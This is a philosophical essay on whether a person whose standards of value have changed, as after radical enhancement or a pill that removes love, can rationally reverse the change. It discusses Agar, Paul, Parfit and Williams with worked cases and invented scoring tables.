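# Whether a change in one's own standards of value can be rationally reversed

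## What it means to change one's standards of value

Some changes in a person's life also change the standards by which the person judges that life. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who writes about human enhancement, illustrates this with Don Siegel's 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over while they sleep. Whoever wakes up still has the old memories and knows the neighbours, but no longer feels love or ambition and does not miss either. These "pod people" find life easier this way, and they set about converting everyone who is left.

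Agar draws two claims from the story, which Davies (2017) sets side by side in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. The first is that being a pod person is not objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lot. The second is that a human would still be making a mistake in becoming one, even if she knew that afterwards she would have reason to be glad of it. It is not obvious that anyone can hold both claims at once. A person's evaluative standards are whatever she uses to judge experiences, achievements and ways of living as better or worse. The humans in the film judge conversion by their earlier standards, the ones they hold before it happens, while the pod people judge it by their later standards, so the two groups may disagree even if both have all the facts right.

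The philosophical literature offers an answer, though not everyone accepts it, to a viewer who could object that the film shows killings and leaves nobody whose standards have changed. Chan (2019), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, distinguishes being the same individual from having the same practical identity, by which she means a person's core preferences, life goals and way of getting about in the world. Someone can keep the first and lose the second. Similarly, according to Davies, Agar sets aside what makes someone the same individual over time and asks what makes continued existence worth having. On either account, one person can hold first one set of standards and then another, which is all the rest of this discussion assumes.

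### Agar's definition

Agar (2013), in *Truly Human Enhancement*, calls this sort of event a transformative change. As McBain (2014) summarizes it in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, a transformative change alters someone's mental or physical characteristics in a way that "causes and justifies" a significant change in how that person evaluates a wide range of their own experiences, beliefs or achievements. The words "significant" and "wide range" exclude small shifts, such as losing a taste for jazz.

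A transformative change, in Agar's sense, must justify a person's new evaluations as well as cause them. Two strong amateur chess players might both come to think their past victories worthless. The first feels contempt for her victories because she was hypnotised, but her play hasn't changed, and nothing about her or the games supports her new view. The second has gained vastly greater powers of calculation, and now sees through her old games as easily as an adult sees through noughts and crosses. Her boredom fits her new abilities, so only she has undergone a transformative change.

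When a change in someone's standards of value warrants her new evaluations, she need not be confused. We therefore can't assume that she would see a mistake if she thought harder, though sometimes she would. For example, an adult who no longer enjoys peekaboo has not made a mistake about it, and McBain reports that Agar counts a child's maturing as a positive transformative change. Agar also allows for negative transformative changes, so whether a particular one is for the better takes a separate argument.

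Agar has not always included the condition. Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, say only that a transformative change makes a big difference to how much a person values what she has lived through or achieved. That description is purely causal, and the hypnotised player would satisfy it. The longer definition is better to argue from but harder to apply, because it raises the question of what provides the justification. If pod evaluations were correct for everybody, a human who resisted conversion would be resisting the correct evaluations. Agar avoids this by denying, as Davies reports, that there is any truly objective standpoint from which to compare human values with pod values. On his view, each group's evaluations suit that group. A reader who thinks that some ways of valuing are right for everyone will reject this, and will find the two claims about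 the film much harder to combine.

Davies accepts the general idea but drops the reference to species. In his view, a value's claim on a person depends on how much it matters to her, whether or not it is typical of human beings. His example is a young radical who worries that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. Her father's values are human ones, but she may still have reason to resist the change, or at least to arrange things so that her later self finds capitalist ambitions harder to satisfy. If Davies is right, the problem can arise without aliens or new technology.

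### Facts, tastes and standards

The young radical is also useful for separating three things that people run together when they say that somebody's values have changed.

Suppose a woman learns that the workers' cooperative she has been supporting underpays its staff. She withdraws her support and thinks worse of the years she gave it. Her judgement has changed a great deal, but her standards have not. She wanted fair treatment for workers before, and the news matters to her because she still wants it. If the report turned out to be false, she would go back to her old opinion at once.

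Suppose a woman acquires a taste for opera. She now enjoys evenings that would once have bored her, and she spends money on them that used to go elsewhere. This change goes further than learning a fact, because she responds to opera differently. But she is still applying the same standard of value, since she always thought that enjoyment counted for something in a life, and opera is now one more thing she enjoys. She has no reason to think the years without it were misspent.

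Now suppose she comes to measure a working life by the money it makes. She remembers her years of campaigning accurately and learns nothing new about them, but she used to be proud of them and now sees them as a waste. Her standards have changed, and the surest sign of this is that she judges her past differently without having learned anything new about it.

The borders between the three kinds of change are not sharp. Someone who learns enough facts of the right kind can gradually lose a standard, and a taste can grow until someone arranges their life around it. Religious conversion is hard to classify because it looks like a change of belief but can alter a person's whole way of life, as Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus did in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example.

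### What foresight does not settle

The philosopher L. A. Paul uses a similar word for a partly different idea. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that transform people in two ways. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with Paul's example of durian, a fruit with a notorious smell. Someone who has never eaten it cannot learn from other people's reports how it tastes or how she will value the taste. An experience transforms someone personally if it radically alters her core preferences, values or goals, and so changes, in Paul's phrase, "what it is like for you to be you".

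According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a first taste of Vegemite probably transforms a person epistemically but not personally. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, is supposed to do both, because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like and having a child changes the parent's priorities. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, notes that what a person learns from an experience is sometimes significant enough to transform her personally as well.

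Most of the dispute over Paul's work concerns the epistemic half. Harman (2015) points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling may already know a fair amount about parenthood. Paul replies that such a person had the transformative experience earlier. Others attribute the difficulty to weak imagination, which practice or good novels might improve. Lyreskog and McKeown extend the question to enhancement. They argue that it may be impossible in principle to choose certain enhancements rationally, because a rational choice requires sufficient information and, by definition, that information is unavailable before a transformative experience.

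Rational irreversibility depends on the personal kind of transformation, which arguments from missing information do not address. A perfect preview would remove the difficulty that Lyreskog and McKeown describe, but not the one that Agar describes. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) supposes that people facing conversion are already convinced that they will have very positive experiences as pod aliens, and asks what they should do given that knowledge.

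Derek Parfit's 1984 story of a young Russian shows the same thing without aliens. The Russian is a socialist who stands to inherit a fortune, and he realises that wealth may make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. He is troubled because he knows how rich men live and understands quite well how contented he might be.

Standard decision theory ranks options by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the Russian is certain how each choice would turn out, so that every probability is 1, and scores the two lives out of ten (the figures are invented). By his earlier standards, the socialist's life gets 9 and the landowner's 2. By the standards he would acquire as a landowner, the socialist's life gets 3 and the landowner's 8. He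 knows all four scores, but staying a socialist ranks higher on the earlier ones and becoming a landowner ranks higher on the later ones, and no further fact about either life determines which he should use.

Waiting to see how it turns out will not help him much either, because he will approve of his decision whichever way he goes. He will rate his life a 9 by his present standards if he stays as he is, and an 8 by his new standards if he changes.

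### Moderate and radical enhancement

Agar developed these ideas to decide how far people should go in improving themselves. He endorses moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes his definitions of both. Moderate enhancement improves a person's important abilities and attributes, but no further than today's human limits or slightly beyond them. Radical enhancement takes them to a point where they "greatly exceed" those limits.

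In his examples, a genetic modification that gave someone the prowess of today's elite athletes would be moderate. Radical enhancement would mean being dramatically smarter than Albert Einstein, running dramatically faster than Usain Bolt, or living far longer than Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Some cases are harder to classify. Blackford leaves open whether a sprinter who runs 100 metres in 9.2 seconds with the help of a drug is radically enhanced, but a person with built-in technology who accelerates like a cheetah clearly is. Agar directs his criticism at the clear cases of radical enhancement.

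These definitions measure abilities, whereas the definition of transformative change concerns standards. A great gain in ability doesn't by definition disturb a person's standards, so Agar has to argue that it would. Part of his case is about marriage. He argues that someone whose mind had grown far beyond her husband's would find many of their shared interests too simple to enjoy, and the relationship might come to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both of them had the enhancement, he thinks their interests would probably diverge. Davies finds some of these psychological predictions too pessimistic, though he agrees that the worry has force for people whose relationships are central to who they take themselves to be. A change in standards also doesn't require a gain in ability, since the young radical could change hers completely without one.

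### Three ways for a change to be permanent

The word "irrevocable" in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the subject comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 work on life's big decisions. It covers at least three situations.

A change is physically irreversible if no available means can undo it, whatever anyone wants. A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney by mistake has made such a change, though the patient may have every reason to want the kidney back. Other changes can be undone, but only through sacrifices that hardly anyone would make. A family that has sold its farm and emigrated could in principle return and buy the land back, but by then the children have settled in the new country and the price of the land has doubled.

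A change is rationally irreversible if the person's later standards give her no sufficient reason to undo it, even if undoing it is possible and easy. Imagine that radical enhancement came as an implant with an off switch that is easy to use and restores the old mind exactly. The enhanced person knows this but never uses the switch, because by her present standards she has no reason to want her old mind back. An engineer would call the implant reversible, but someone who agreed to it because of the switch, planning to go back if the enhancement proved a mistake, would have misjudged how well the switch protected her.

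Neither medicine nor money gives a person a reason to reverse a change if she has none, though medicine may one day make physically irreversible changes reversible and money can cover the cost.

A rationally irreversible change is often also self-endorsing, which means it counts as an improvement by the later standards. Pod people, for example, think themselves better off. But a change can be rationally irreversible without being self-endorsing, because someone indifferent between her old and new conditions would also have no sufficient reason to go back. McBain puts Agar's thought slightly differently: after a transformative change, a person may no longer be able to see that she made an error. This wording suggests that she has a reason to go back but can't see it, whereas under the definition above she has none by her own standards. A friend with a good memory might be able to point out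 a reason she has overlooked, but it is less clear what the friend could do if she has none.

Agar claims rational irreversibility only for some transformative changes. The first question is whether he is right about any of them, or whether a person who has acquired new standards can have good reason, in her own judgment, to return to the old ones. The second question is whether gradual change is safer. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) proposes to reach radical enhancement through a long series of moderate ones, each small enough for people to keep their values and their sense of who they are. Such small steps might protect the earlier standards or only make their loss harder to notice. The third question is whether the reasoning extends beyond single lives to value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern a society or a technology stay fixed for a very long time.

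## The argument that some changes cannot be rationally reversed

Agar discusses this idea briefly in the first chapter of *Truly Human Enhancement*, under the heading "The Rational Irreversibility of Some Transformative Changes". McBain writes "many" rather than "some" when summarizing the discussion. On either wording, a person could go through a transformative change and still have good reason to undo it. A change must therefore meet a condition beyond the definition of a transformative change to be rationally irreversible.

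Agar and McDonald argue that almost everyone has a compelling reason to refuse too much enhancement because of what they would lose, including their relationships with other human beings. But a person has that reason only while she cares about those relationships, and after the change she may not. The biblical story of Job, which their title refers to, can illustrate the difference between losing something and ceasing to care about it. Job loses all his children and later has others, but nothing in the story requires his standards to change along with his fortunes. He can love the younger children and still count the deaths of the first ones as a loss, and he would have every reason to take them back if he could. He would no longer have that reason if he had stopped caring about the dead children.

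### An error she cannot see, or no reason to go back

In McBain's wording, the changed person may be unable to see her error. On this hidden-error reading, she has a reason to reverse the change but cannot detect it, like a man with no sense of smell in a kitchen full of gas. Someone else could point the reason out to her. On the no-reason reading, she has overlooked nothing, so other people could only tell her things she already knows.

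The evidence favours the no-reason reading of Agar. His definition, as Blackford quotes it, allows that experiences "properly viewed as very valuable" before a change may be significantly less valuable after it. Agar writes that they are less valuable, not just that they seem so. Davies likewise reports that Agar thinks someone who became a pod person would have reason to be glad of it, not just feel glad. A hidden error also has to remain an error whichever standards one uses to judge it, which is hard to reconcile with Agar's denial that there is any objective standpoint for comparing human values with pod values.

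Agar says something similar about himself in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), a reply to John Danaher's series of articles on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman or being a chimpanzee, but that his own particular values make it "prudentially wrong" for him to become either, meaning wrong from the point of view of his own good. He does not consider what would follow if he had already become posthuman. But if a person's particular values settle what is prudentially wrong for him, a posthuman Agar's values might well make it prudentially wrong for him to become human again.

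McBain's wording can still be accurate in one sense. A lapsed Catholic may know which missed Masses she would once have counted as sins, yet feel no need to confess them. She can see that she has gone wrong by her former standards, but she can't regard this as going wrong by any standard she now accepts.

### The argument in steps

The following is a reconstruction of the no-reason reading, not Agar's own wording.

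1. The change replaces the person's earlier standards with later ones.
2. After the change, the weight of any reason for undoing it depends on the standards she then has.
3. Those later standards rank the new life above the old one.
4. So she has no sufficient reason to undo the change, even if undoing it is easy.

In this example, a woman called Ruth has received the implant with the off switch discussed earlier. The scores below are invented.

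| | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's earlier standards | 70 | 40 |
| Ruth's later standards | 20 | 90 |

Using the switch would mean an unpleasant afternoon for Ruth, which she now scores as a loss of 5. She scores the life she would go back to at 20, so going back is worth 15 to her. She scores her present life at 90, so she stays, although the switch works perfectly. She would go back only if doing so brought added benefits worth more than 75 points. Even without the unpleasant afternoon, she would be comparing 90 with 20.

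In general, a person has sufficient reason to return to her old life only if, by her later standards, its value exceeds that of her new life by more than the burden of returning. If the old life is no better by those standards, she lacks sufficient reason to return even if returning would be no burden, so the change is rationally irreversible.

Ruth's earlier scores play no part in this calculation. If they were all multiplied by ten, or crossed out, she would still compare 90 with 15. The argument therefore doesn't require comparing 90 by her later standards with 70 by her earlier ones, a comparison that may make no sense. The earlier scores only explain why someone might call the operation a mistake, since by the standards Ruth had when she agreed to it, she gave up a life worth 70 for one worth 40.

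### Why an addict is different

People also stay in a condition because leaving it is too hard. Suppose a man has become addicted to a drug. By his current standards, his old life scores 60 and his present one 30, but withdrawal would subtract 50 from the value of going back. Going back is therefore worth only 10, which is less than 30, so he stays.

To an observer, the addict and Ruth look alike, because each has a way back and doesn't take it. But the addict prefers his old life, so a treatment that brought the burden of withdrawal below 30 would give him sufficient reason to quit. If returning were free and painless, he would do it at once, whereas Ruth would still have no reason to use her switch.

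In an article for the IEET, Danaher compares Agar's argument with the decision to start smoking, and his comparison shows how easily the two cases can be confused. He treats the decision as a game between a present and a future self. The present self values the long-term outcome at 1 if he doesn't smoke and at −1 if he does, because smoking damages his health. The future self, by then addicted, values smoking at 1 and not smoking at −1. Danaher concludes that the future self is a competitor whom the present self should either avoid creating or constrain in advance, and he thinks a radically enhanced future self might be the same kind of competitor.

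The game shows why a person can't rely on a later self to protect what she cares about now. But its scores combine how much someone values an outcome with how much he would suffer in changing to it, and the argument about reversal has to keep these apart. Danaher's future smoker gives not smoking a lower score because he would suffer so much from the loss. Without that suffering, he might well prefer to be a non-smoker. Scored the same way, the addict would get 30 for staying and 10 for leaving, and nobody could tell from those figures that a better treatment would free him.

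### What each step needs

The step about replacement looks like the most ambitious part of the argument, since people seldom lose all their standards at once. McBain reports that, on Agar's account, an enhanced person's new standards for what is memorable and valuable would replace the old ones. Danaher explains the mechanism. People remember the past by rebuilding it from stored outlines, which they fill in with what they now know and care about. His example is a 120-kilometre bicycle ride, which was an achievement on the day he wrote but would seem easy to a radically enhanced Danaher, who might not think it worth remembering.

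Agar's illustration comes from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. Anaplian, who was born into a society with roughly sixteenth-century technology, gains great strength and speed, can sense radio waves, and can switch off pain and fatigue at will. Afterwards she cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher points out that she probably had other good reasons for this, because her people were backward and patriarchal. A novel also isn't evidence of what enhancement would do to anyone. The bicycle ride gives the argument little support either, since a person can forget one ride and still value health and effort as much as before.

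Davies quotes a more cautious claim from Agar, that the enhanced person would have "a weaker interest" in keeping her links with her past, which means she would still have some interest in keeping them. Davies also imagines a music lover who, after enhancement, drops Bach for music too complex for anyone to imagine today. She probably still cares about music, and a couple who built their marriage on a shared love of it might go on sharing it.

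Whether Ruth would go back depends on how much of her old outlook survives. Suppose her present judgement gives her earlier standards a share *w* of the weight and her later ones the rest. The two sets of scores now have to be on one scale, because a single person is adding them up. Her old life then scores 20 + 50*w* and her new life 90 − 50*w*. Using the switch takes 5 points off the old life's score, so the old life comes out ahead only if *w* is above 0.75, and she would stay even if her earlier standards kept half the weight.

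That result depends on how strongly the later standards favour the new life. If they gave the old life 45 and the new one 55, a surviving share of just over three eighths would be enough for her to go back. So the argument requires only that the earlier standards lose enough weight, and how much is enough differs from case to case.

The step about reasons can be read as a modest claim or a contentious one. The modest claim, which is fairly safe, is that a person's current values, rather than her former ones, will move her to act. The more contentious claim is that her current values also determine what she has reason to do. Agar's remark about chimpanzees suggests that he accepts the second claim, at least about a person's own good. Blackford takes a similar view. Discussing Ted Chu, a writer who wants humanity to serve the evolution of the cosmos, he asks how anyone could be rationally bound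 by a goal that doesn't accord with their own "deep and persistent desires or values".

Someone who believes in objective value would say that a torturer has reason to stop even if stopping serves nothing he cares about. By the same reasoning, if Ruth's old life really was better, she might have reason to use the switch whatever her present standards are. She would then be like the man in the kitchen full of gas, and the hidden-error reading would be correct. The choice between the two readings therefore depends both on what Agar meant and on whether a person can have reasons that she cannot recognize by her own standards.

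Agar himself does not think people's choices should always follow their present values. In the letter he says that parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, even if the child argues well for it, because the adult the child will become is better informed and would probably reject the choice. This exception does not support the view that Ruth should defer to her earlier self, who had lived only one of the two lives Ruth has now lived.

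The weakest step is the claim that the later standards favour the new life. The conclusion follows from this claim and the step about reasons alone. The replacement of standards only explains how someone who once preferred the old life could come to prefer the new one. But a transformative change, by definition, leaves open which life she ends up preferring.

The chess player whose ability to calculate has been greatly enhanced may be a counterexample. Davies explains that Agar borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between the external goods of an activity, such as prize money and glory, and the internal goods that come only from taking part in it. The enhanced player can win more tournaments, but she may no longer find the internal goods of chess in them. She thinks the chess in her old victories was feeble, but she may still think the years when chess absorbed her were better than the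 years since. If she values those years at 60 and her present life at 40, she has sufficient reason to go back if going back loses her less than 20 in value, so she can rationally reverse a transformative change.

Agar's argument that radical enhancement would deprive people of internal goods makes it harder for him to show that the change could not be rationally reversed, because people who have lost something valuable often miss it. For the loss to be rationally irreversible, the enhancement would have to take away both the goods and most of the person's regard for them. Both happen by stipulation in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, but for an actual enhancement someone would have to show that they would happen together. Evidence that enhanced people would find human chess boring does not show this, since they might be just as bored with everything else.

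### Good changes can be irreversible too

The four steps don't imply that Ruth's operation was bad. Suppose her old life had scored 40 by her earlier standards and the enhanced one 70. She would then have made no mistake by either set of standards, and she would still be comparing 90 with 15.

Many welcome changes have this form. A man who grew up despising people of another faith might lose the prejudice over years of working alongside them. If a cheap pill could bring it back, he would have no reason to take it. His change is as rationally irreversible as anything in Agar's examples, yet hardly anyone would think that he had fallen into a trap.

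Someone who wants to use the argument against enhancement must therefore show separately that the change would be for the worse. Agar recognizes this, and a later section of the same chapter discusses radical enhancement as a negative transformative change. The argument also does not rule out other people having reason to want the change undone. Ruth's husband, judging by his own standards, may have good reason to wish she would use the switch.

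A reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* wonders whether Agar resembles earlier opponents of change. Anti-Communist Americans at the time of the film, Romans faced with the early Christians, and white southerners who opposed racial integration all saw the changes they resisted as radical threats to their fundamental values. A segregationist could have used Agar's reasoning to argue that once the schools were integrated, his grandchildren would grow up with standards that gave them no wish to segregate the schools again, so nobody would be left to correct the mistake. He would have been right about the standards many of those grandchildren came to hold.

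Blackford also suggests that if earlier generations had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war.

The best reply accepts that the two changes are alike in being irreversible. The segregationist may be right that his grandchildren won't want to go back, but this gives him no case against integration, because showing that a change is irreversible does not show that it is bad. Segregation was wrong because of what it did to black Americans, who had a claim to equal treatment whatever their white neighbours valued. Agar's argument about reversal concerns a person's own good. Someone who declines an implant because she loves her husband and her work does not deny anyone else equal treatment, so she can give her own attachments a weight that the segregationist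 was not entitled to give his.

This reply supports a person who refuses enhancement for herself. It gives much weaker support to someone who wants to forbid enhancement to everybody, because a ban would impose one group's attachments on people who do not share them. Defenders of a ban could not justify it merely by saying how much they value human life as it is, or by predicting that the enhanced would never want to return, because the segregationist could have made both points about his own way of life. They would need to show that enhancement harms the people who choose it or harms others.

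## Reasons a changed person could have for going back

Simon loved his wife Helen and their daughter, and worried about them so much that he could hardly work. In a bad year he took a pill that removed his capacity for love. He kept his memories, his intelligence and his job designing bridges. He has an antidote in the bathroom cabinet, a harmless tablet that would restore the capacity exactly as it was. He has left it there for two years because he prefers his life as it is.

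According to the argument about reversal, Simon has no sufficient reason to take the tablet because the pill replaced his earlier standards, the weight of his reasons now depends on his later ones, and these favour his present life. Someone who thinks he could still have good reason to take the tablet can challenge any of these premises or deny that the conclusion follows from them.

### What the pill left behind

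Losing a capacity is different from losing a standard. A pianist who goes deaf can no longer enjoy music, but she may still think it one of the best things in life and gladly accept a cure. In the same way, Simon may feel nothing for Helen and still think that a life with love is better than one without. In that case the pill did not replace all of his earlier standards.

Other parts of the old outlook might also survive. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1980), uses the term "subjective motivational set" for everything that a person can deliberate from. Besides desires, it can contain dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects. A pill that wiped out Simon's emotional reactions might leave his opinion of what makes a good marriage, or his project of seeing his daughter through university.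 Either could count in favour of the tablet. As with Ruth, whether that is enough depends on how much of the old outlook remains, and if all of it has been replaced, he no longer has this reason.

A sceptic could reply that Simon has kept only a weakened version of the old standard. Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, takes from the philosopher John McDowell the idea that some considerations, properly appreciated, "silence" others instead of outweighing them. A loving father whose daughter has a fever does not weigh it against a quiet evening, because the evening no longer counts. Simon now weighs the two, and even if he gives the fever more weight, he no longer thinks about it as he used to. Faulkner concludes that nobody can hold two such sets of values, with their ways of deliberating, at the same time.

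Simon can still have a reason to go back, even if that is right about how the loving father thinks. Many people who never go to the opera are glad it exists, and some would pay a little to keep it going. Simon might regard love the same way. Whether that is enough to get him to the cabinet depends on how much he enjoys his quiet evenings.

### A new life that disappoints

Even if none of his earlier standards survived, Simon might find that his new life fails by his new ones. Suppose he now cares about good bridges more than anything else. His colleagues find him cold and have stopped bringing him their problems, so he hears about faults too late and his bridges are worse than they were. He then has a reason to go back, because his present life is not better by his present standards. This reason doesn't depend on his earlier standards, so he can have it however much they have changed. The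 enhanced chess player who misses the years when chess absorbed her has the same sort of reason.

Simon might have this reason without knowing it. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong, because he wants gin. People can also overlook reasons they do have, because they don't know some fact or haven't imagined an outcome vividly enough. If Simon believes that the pill has made him a better engineer, a colleague could use the inspection reports to show him that it hasn't.

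But a disappointed man has reason to improve his life, and going back is only one way to do that. Simon could hire a deputy who gets on with people. He has sufficient reason to take the tablet only if, by his present standards, it is better than every other remedy. He might also get used to working alone and come to want nothing else. The pod people, who are content in the story, have no such disappointment. One reviewer of Agar's book adds that they cannot assess their new values critically, so they might not notice a disappointment if they had one.

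Simon's reason for going back also matters. Faulkner retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which a Lieutenant-Colonel repeatedly lends army money to a merchant called Trifonov, who repays it with interest and a present. In Faulkner's version, the officer lends out of friendship, while Trifonov repays only because he wants the next loan. Both think the money should be returned, until the officer is about to lose his command and Trifonov keeps 4,500 roubles. If Simon wants the tablet for the sake of his bridges, his agreement with his earlier self is fragile in the same way, because he would lose interest in the tablet as soon as he found a good deputy.

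### The earlier self as a second opinion

When two equally good accountants add the same column and get different totals, each has reason to doubt his own, however sure he feels. Simon might treat his disagreement with his earlier self the same way. He would keep his present standards but stop assuming that his present life is better, because his earlier self, a competent judge, thought otherwise.

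Simon can have reason to go back without thinking his earlier judgement more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented figures on a shared scale, that he once thought the loveless life 40 points worse than his old one and now thinks it 10 points better. If *p* is the probability that his present judgement is correct, the expected gain from going back is 40(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 40 − 50*p*. This is positive whenever *p* is below 0.8. Simon could be 75 per cent sure that he is right now and still have reason to take the tablet, because he would lose 40 points by wrongly staying as he is and only 10 by wrongly going back.

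The calculation applies only if Simon respects his earlier self's judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people lose the ability to take up each other's perspective when their outlooks differ too much, and the same can happen with their own past. An adult who remembers believing in Santa Claus does not count what he thought at six as evidence. So Simon can still have this reason after a large change in his values, but not after one that makes his earlier self seem like a child to him.

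In his letter to Danaher, Agar says he thinks a person's authority over the direction of his life comes from his rational capacities. This suggests testing whether a change improved the person's reasoning. The pill did not improve Simon's, so he cannot dismiss his earlier self as less rational. But like Ruth, he has the advantage of having tried both lives.

Simon has to weigh this advantage against the way he came by his new opinion. In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler (2020) distinguishes learning, through study or argument for example, from processes that merely control what someone believes, such as propaganda. Simon has learned things in two years of living without love, but he learned nothing from the pill itself. If a pill had made him believe that the Earth is 7,000 years old, he would have good reason to distrust the belief once he found out where it came from.

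Schwenkler's main question is whether someone should avoid an experience because she foresees that it will leave her with false beliefs. For instance, a secret agent who has to live among extremists may worry that living among them will soften her opposition to their ideas. Simon could have the same worry about the tablet, which would restore his belief that nothing matters as much as Helen and their daughter. He now thinks that belief is false.

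Schwenkler answers that this worry justifies a refusal only if the person knows the truth rather than merely believing it. He gives the example of someone who goes home to turn off the stove. If she knows that the stove is on, that fact can explain and justify her trip. If she has turned it off and forgotten, only her belief that it is on explains why she goes. Likewise, someone who knows that something is true can use that fact as a reason to avoid whatever would make her deny it. A conspiracy theorist who refuses to read the newspapers has only his belief to reason from, which doesn't give him a comparable justification even if he is right by luck.

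Schwenkler admits that people often cannot tell whether they know something or only believe it, but replies that he set out to explain how a refusal can be rational, not to give a method for deciding each case. Simon's case is fairly clear, though, because he got his low opinion of love largely from a pill. He probably does not *know* that love matters less than he used to think, so he cannot rationally refuse the tablet just because it would change his mind.

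This removes an objection to the tablet but does not yet give a reason to take it. In Schwenkler's view, people should welcome a change of belief to the extent that it comes through learning. The tablet would give Simon back a way of learning if love shows a person what other people are worth, as sight shows him colours, but it would be one more manipulation if love only makes people seem to be worth more. The earlier Simon would have said that love shows people's worth, and the present Simon says that it only makes them seem to be worth more. Schwenkler describes the same circle in an atheist wondering whether to attend an emotional religious revival. Her opinion of religious experience depends on the beliefs that the revival might change.

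Faulkner uses the philosopher Michael Lynch's account of deep disagreement to explain why the circle is hard to leave. For example, one man dates the Earth by the Bible and another by fossils. Both want to know the Earth's true age, but they trust different methods, they share no further principle that would settle which is better, and each can defend his own method only by relying on it. If Simon's disagreement with his earlier self were this deep, he would have no neutral way to establish that the two are equally competent. It is probably shallower, since they share their memories and agree about nearly everything except love.

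The more serious reply comes from Agar, who denies that there is any objective standpoint from which to compare such lives. The accountants have a correct total to find, but if there is no correct ranking of a life with love and a life without it, the earlier Simon's verdict is evidence only of what he valued. Schwenkler's test would not help either, since it concerns beliefs that can be true or false, and he treats some preferences as more subjective than that.

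### Reasons that Simon does not recognize

Someone who believes in objective value will say that love is good for Simon whatever his present standards are, so he has a reason to take the tablet. On this view, the weight of his reasons doesn't depend on the standards he has now. If the view is right, a person could still have such a reason after any change, including conversion into a pod person.

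Williams is the best-known critic of reasons like this. He distinguishes two readings of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the statement is true only if the action would serve something in the person's motivational set, or something he could come to want by deliberating soundly from it. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever he is motivated to do. His example is Owen Wingrave, in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If the family say that he has a reason to enlist, knowing that no amount of reflection would make him want to, they must mean it externally.

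Williams starts from the premise that a person must be able to act on a reason for action, so the reason must be able to help explain what he does. An external reason cannot explain Owen's action by itself, since it is supposed to hold even while he is unmoved. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, the belief could move him, but he would then have a relevant motivation, and an internal statement would also be true of him. A defender of external reasons therefore has to explain how Owen could reach this belief by reasoning correctly, rather than by being swayed by a stirring speech. But Owen can reason only from motives he already has, so if deliberation would lead him to the belief, the reason was internal all along.

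Williams concludes that external statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He would allow that Helen can sensibly call Simon selfish, or say that everyone would be happier if he took the tablet. But if nothing Simon cares about favours the tablet, even after reflection, Williams would call it "bluff" for her to say that he is irrational to refuse. *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance (2025)* presents this view as the philosophical basis of Williams's liberalism. Simon's case illustrates the connection, because if Helen is certain that he has reasons he cannot find, she may be tempted to act on them for him.

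McDowell replies that someone can come to see a reason without deliberating. Faulkner explains that Owen might undergo a conversion, an intelligible change in what moves him that he does not reach by reasoning from his old motives. Faulkner adds that this would not show that the family is right. The reply allows for external reasons but does little to help Simon act on one. He might see why he should have taken the tablet as soon as he has taken it, but he cannot take it for that reason beforehand.

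A believer in objective value can accept this. Marcus Arvan's entry on transformative experiences in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes people whose preferences change when they suddenly become poor. Their new preferences may be rational in their new situation, even though it would have been objectively better for them never to have become poor. Similarly, Simon may be rational to stay as he is and still be worse off for it. His change would then be a real loss that he could not rationally reverse.

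### A promise made beforehand

The night before he took the pill, Simon promised Helen that he would take the antidote after two years if she asked. She now asks. He still prefers his present life, and by his present standards he is right to. But he also thinks that people should keep their promises, and this may give him sufficient reason to take the antidote. The three premises can therefore all be true without the conclusion following, because a reason for doing something need not come from the merits of the life it leads to.

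Simon's promise gives him this reason for as long as he cares about keeping promises. A pill that removes love might not change that, since most people keep promises to people they do not love. If he stops caring about promises too, he is in the position of Trifonov, who denies ever having received the money. The promise could then bind him only by giving him an external reason, and Williams's objection would apply again.

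Simon might protest that he made the promise for the sake of a love he no longer feels. Helen can answer that she asked for it because his love might fade. He has a better case if he made the promise only to himself, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it. To deny that Simon can release himself, Helen would have to treat the earlier Simon as a separate person whose consent he still needs and can never get. That would give former selves too much power. A man who swore at twenty never to eat with people of another faith, and who has since lost the prejudice, does not owe it to his younger self to keep that oath.

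### Going back without a reason

Helen could also dissolve the tablet in Simon's coffee, or the pill could wear off. He would then love his family again, and he might be grateful, but he would not have gone back for a reason. The argument about reversal does not rule out such events. It concerns what Simon has reason to do, so a rationally irreversible change could still last only a few hours.

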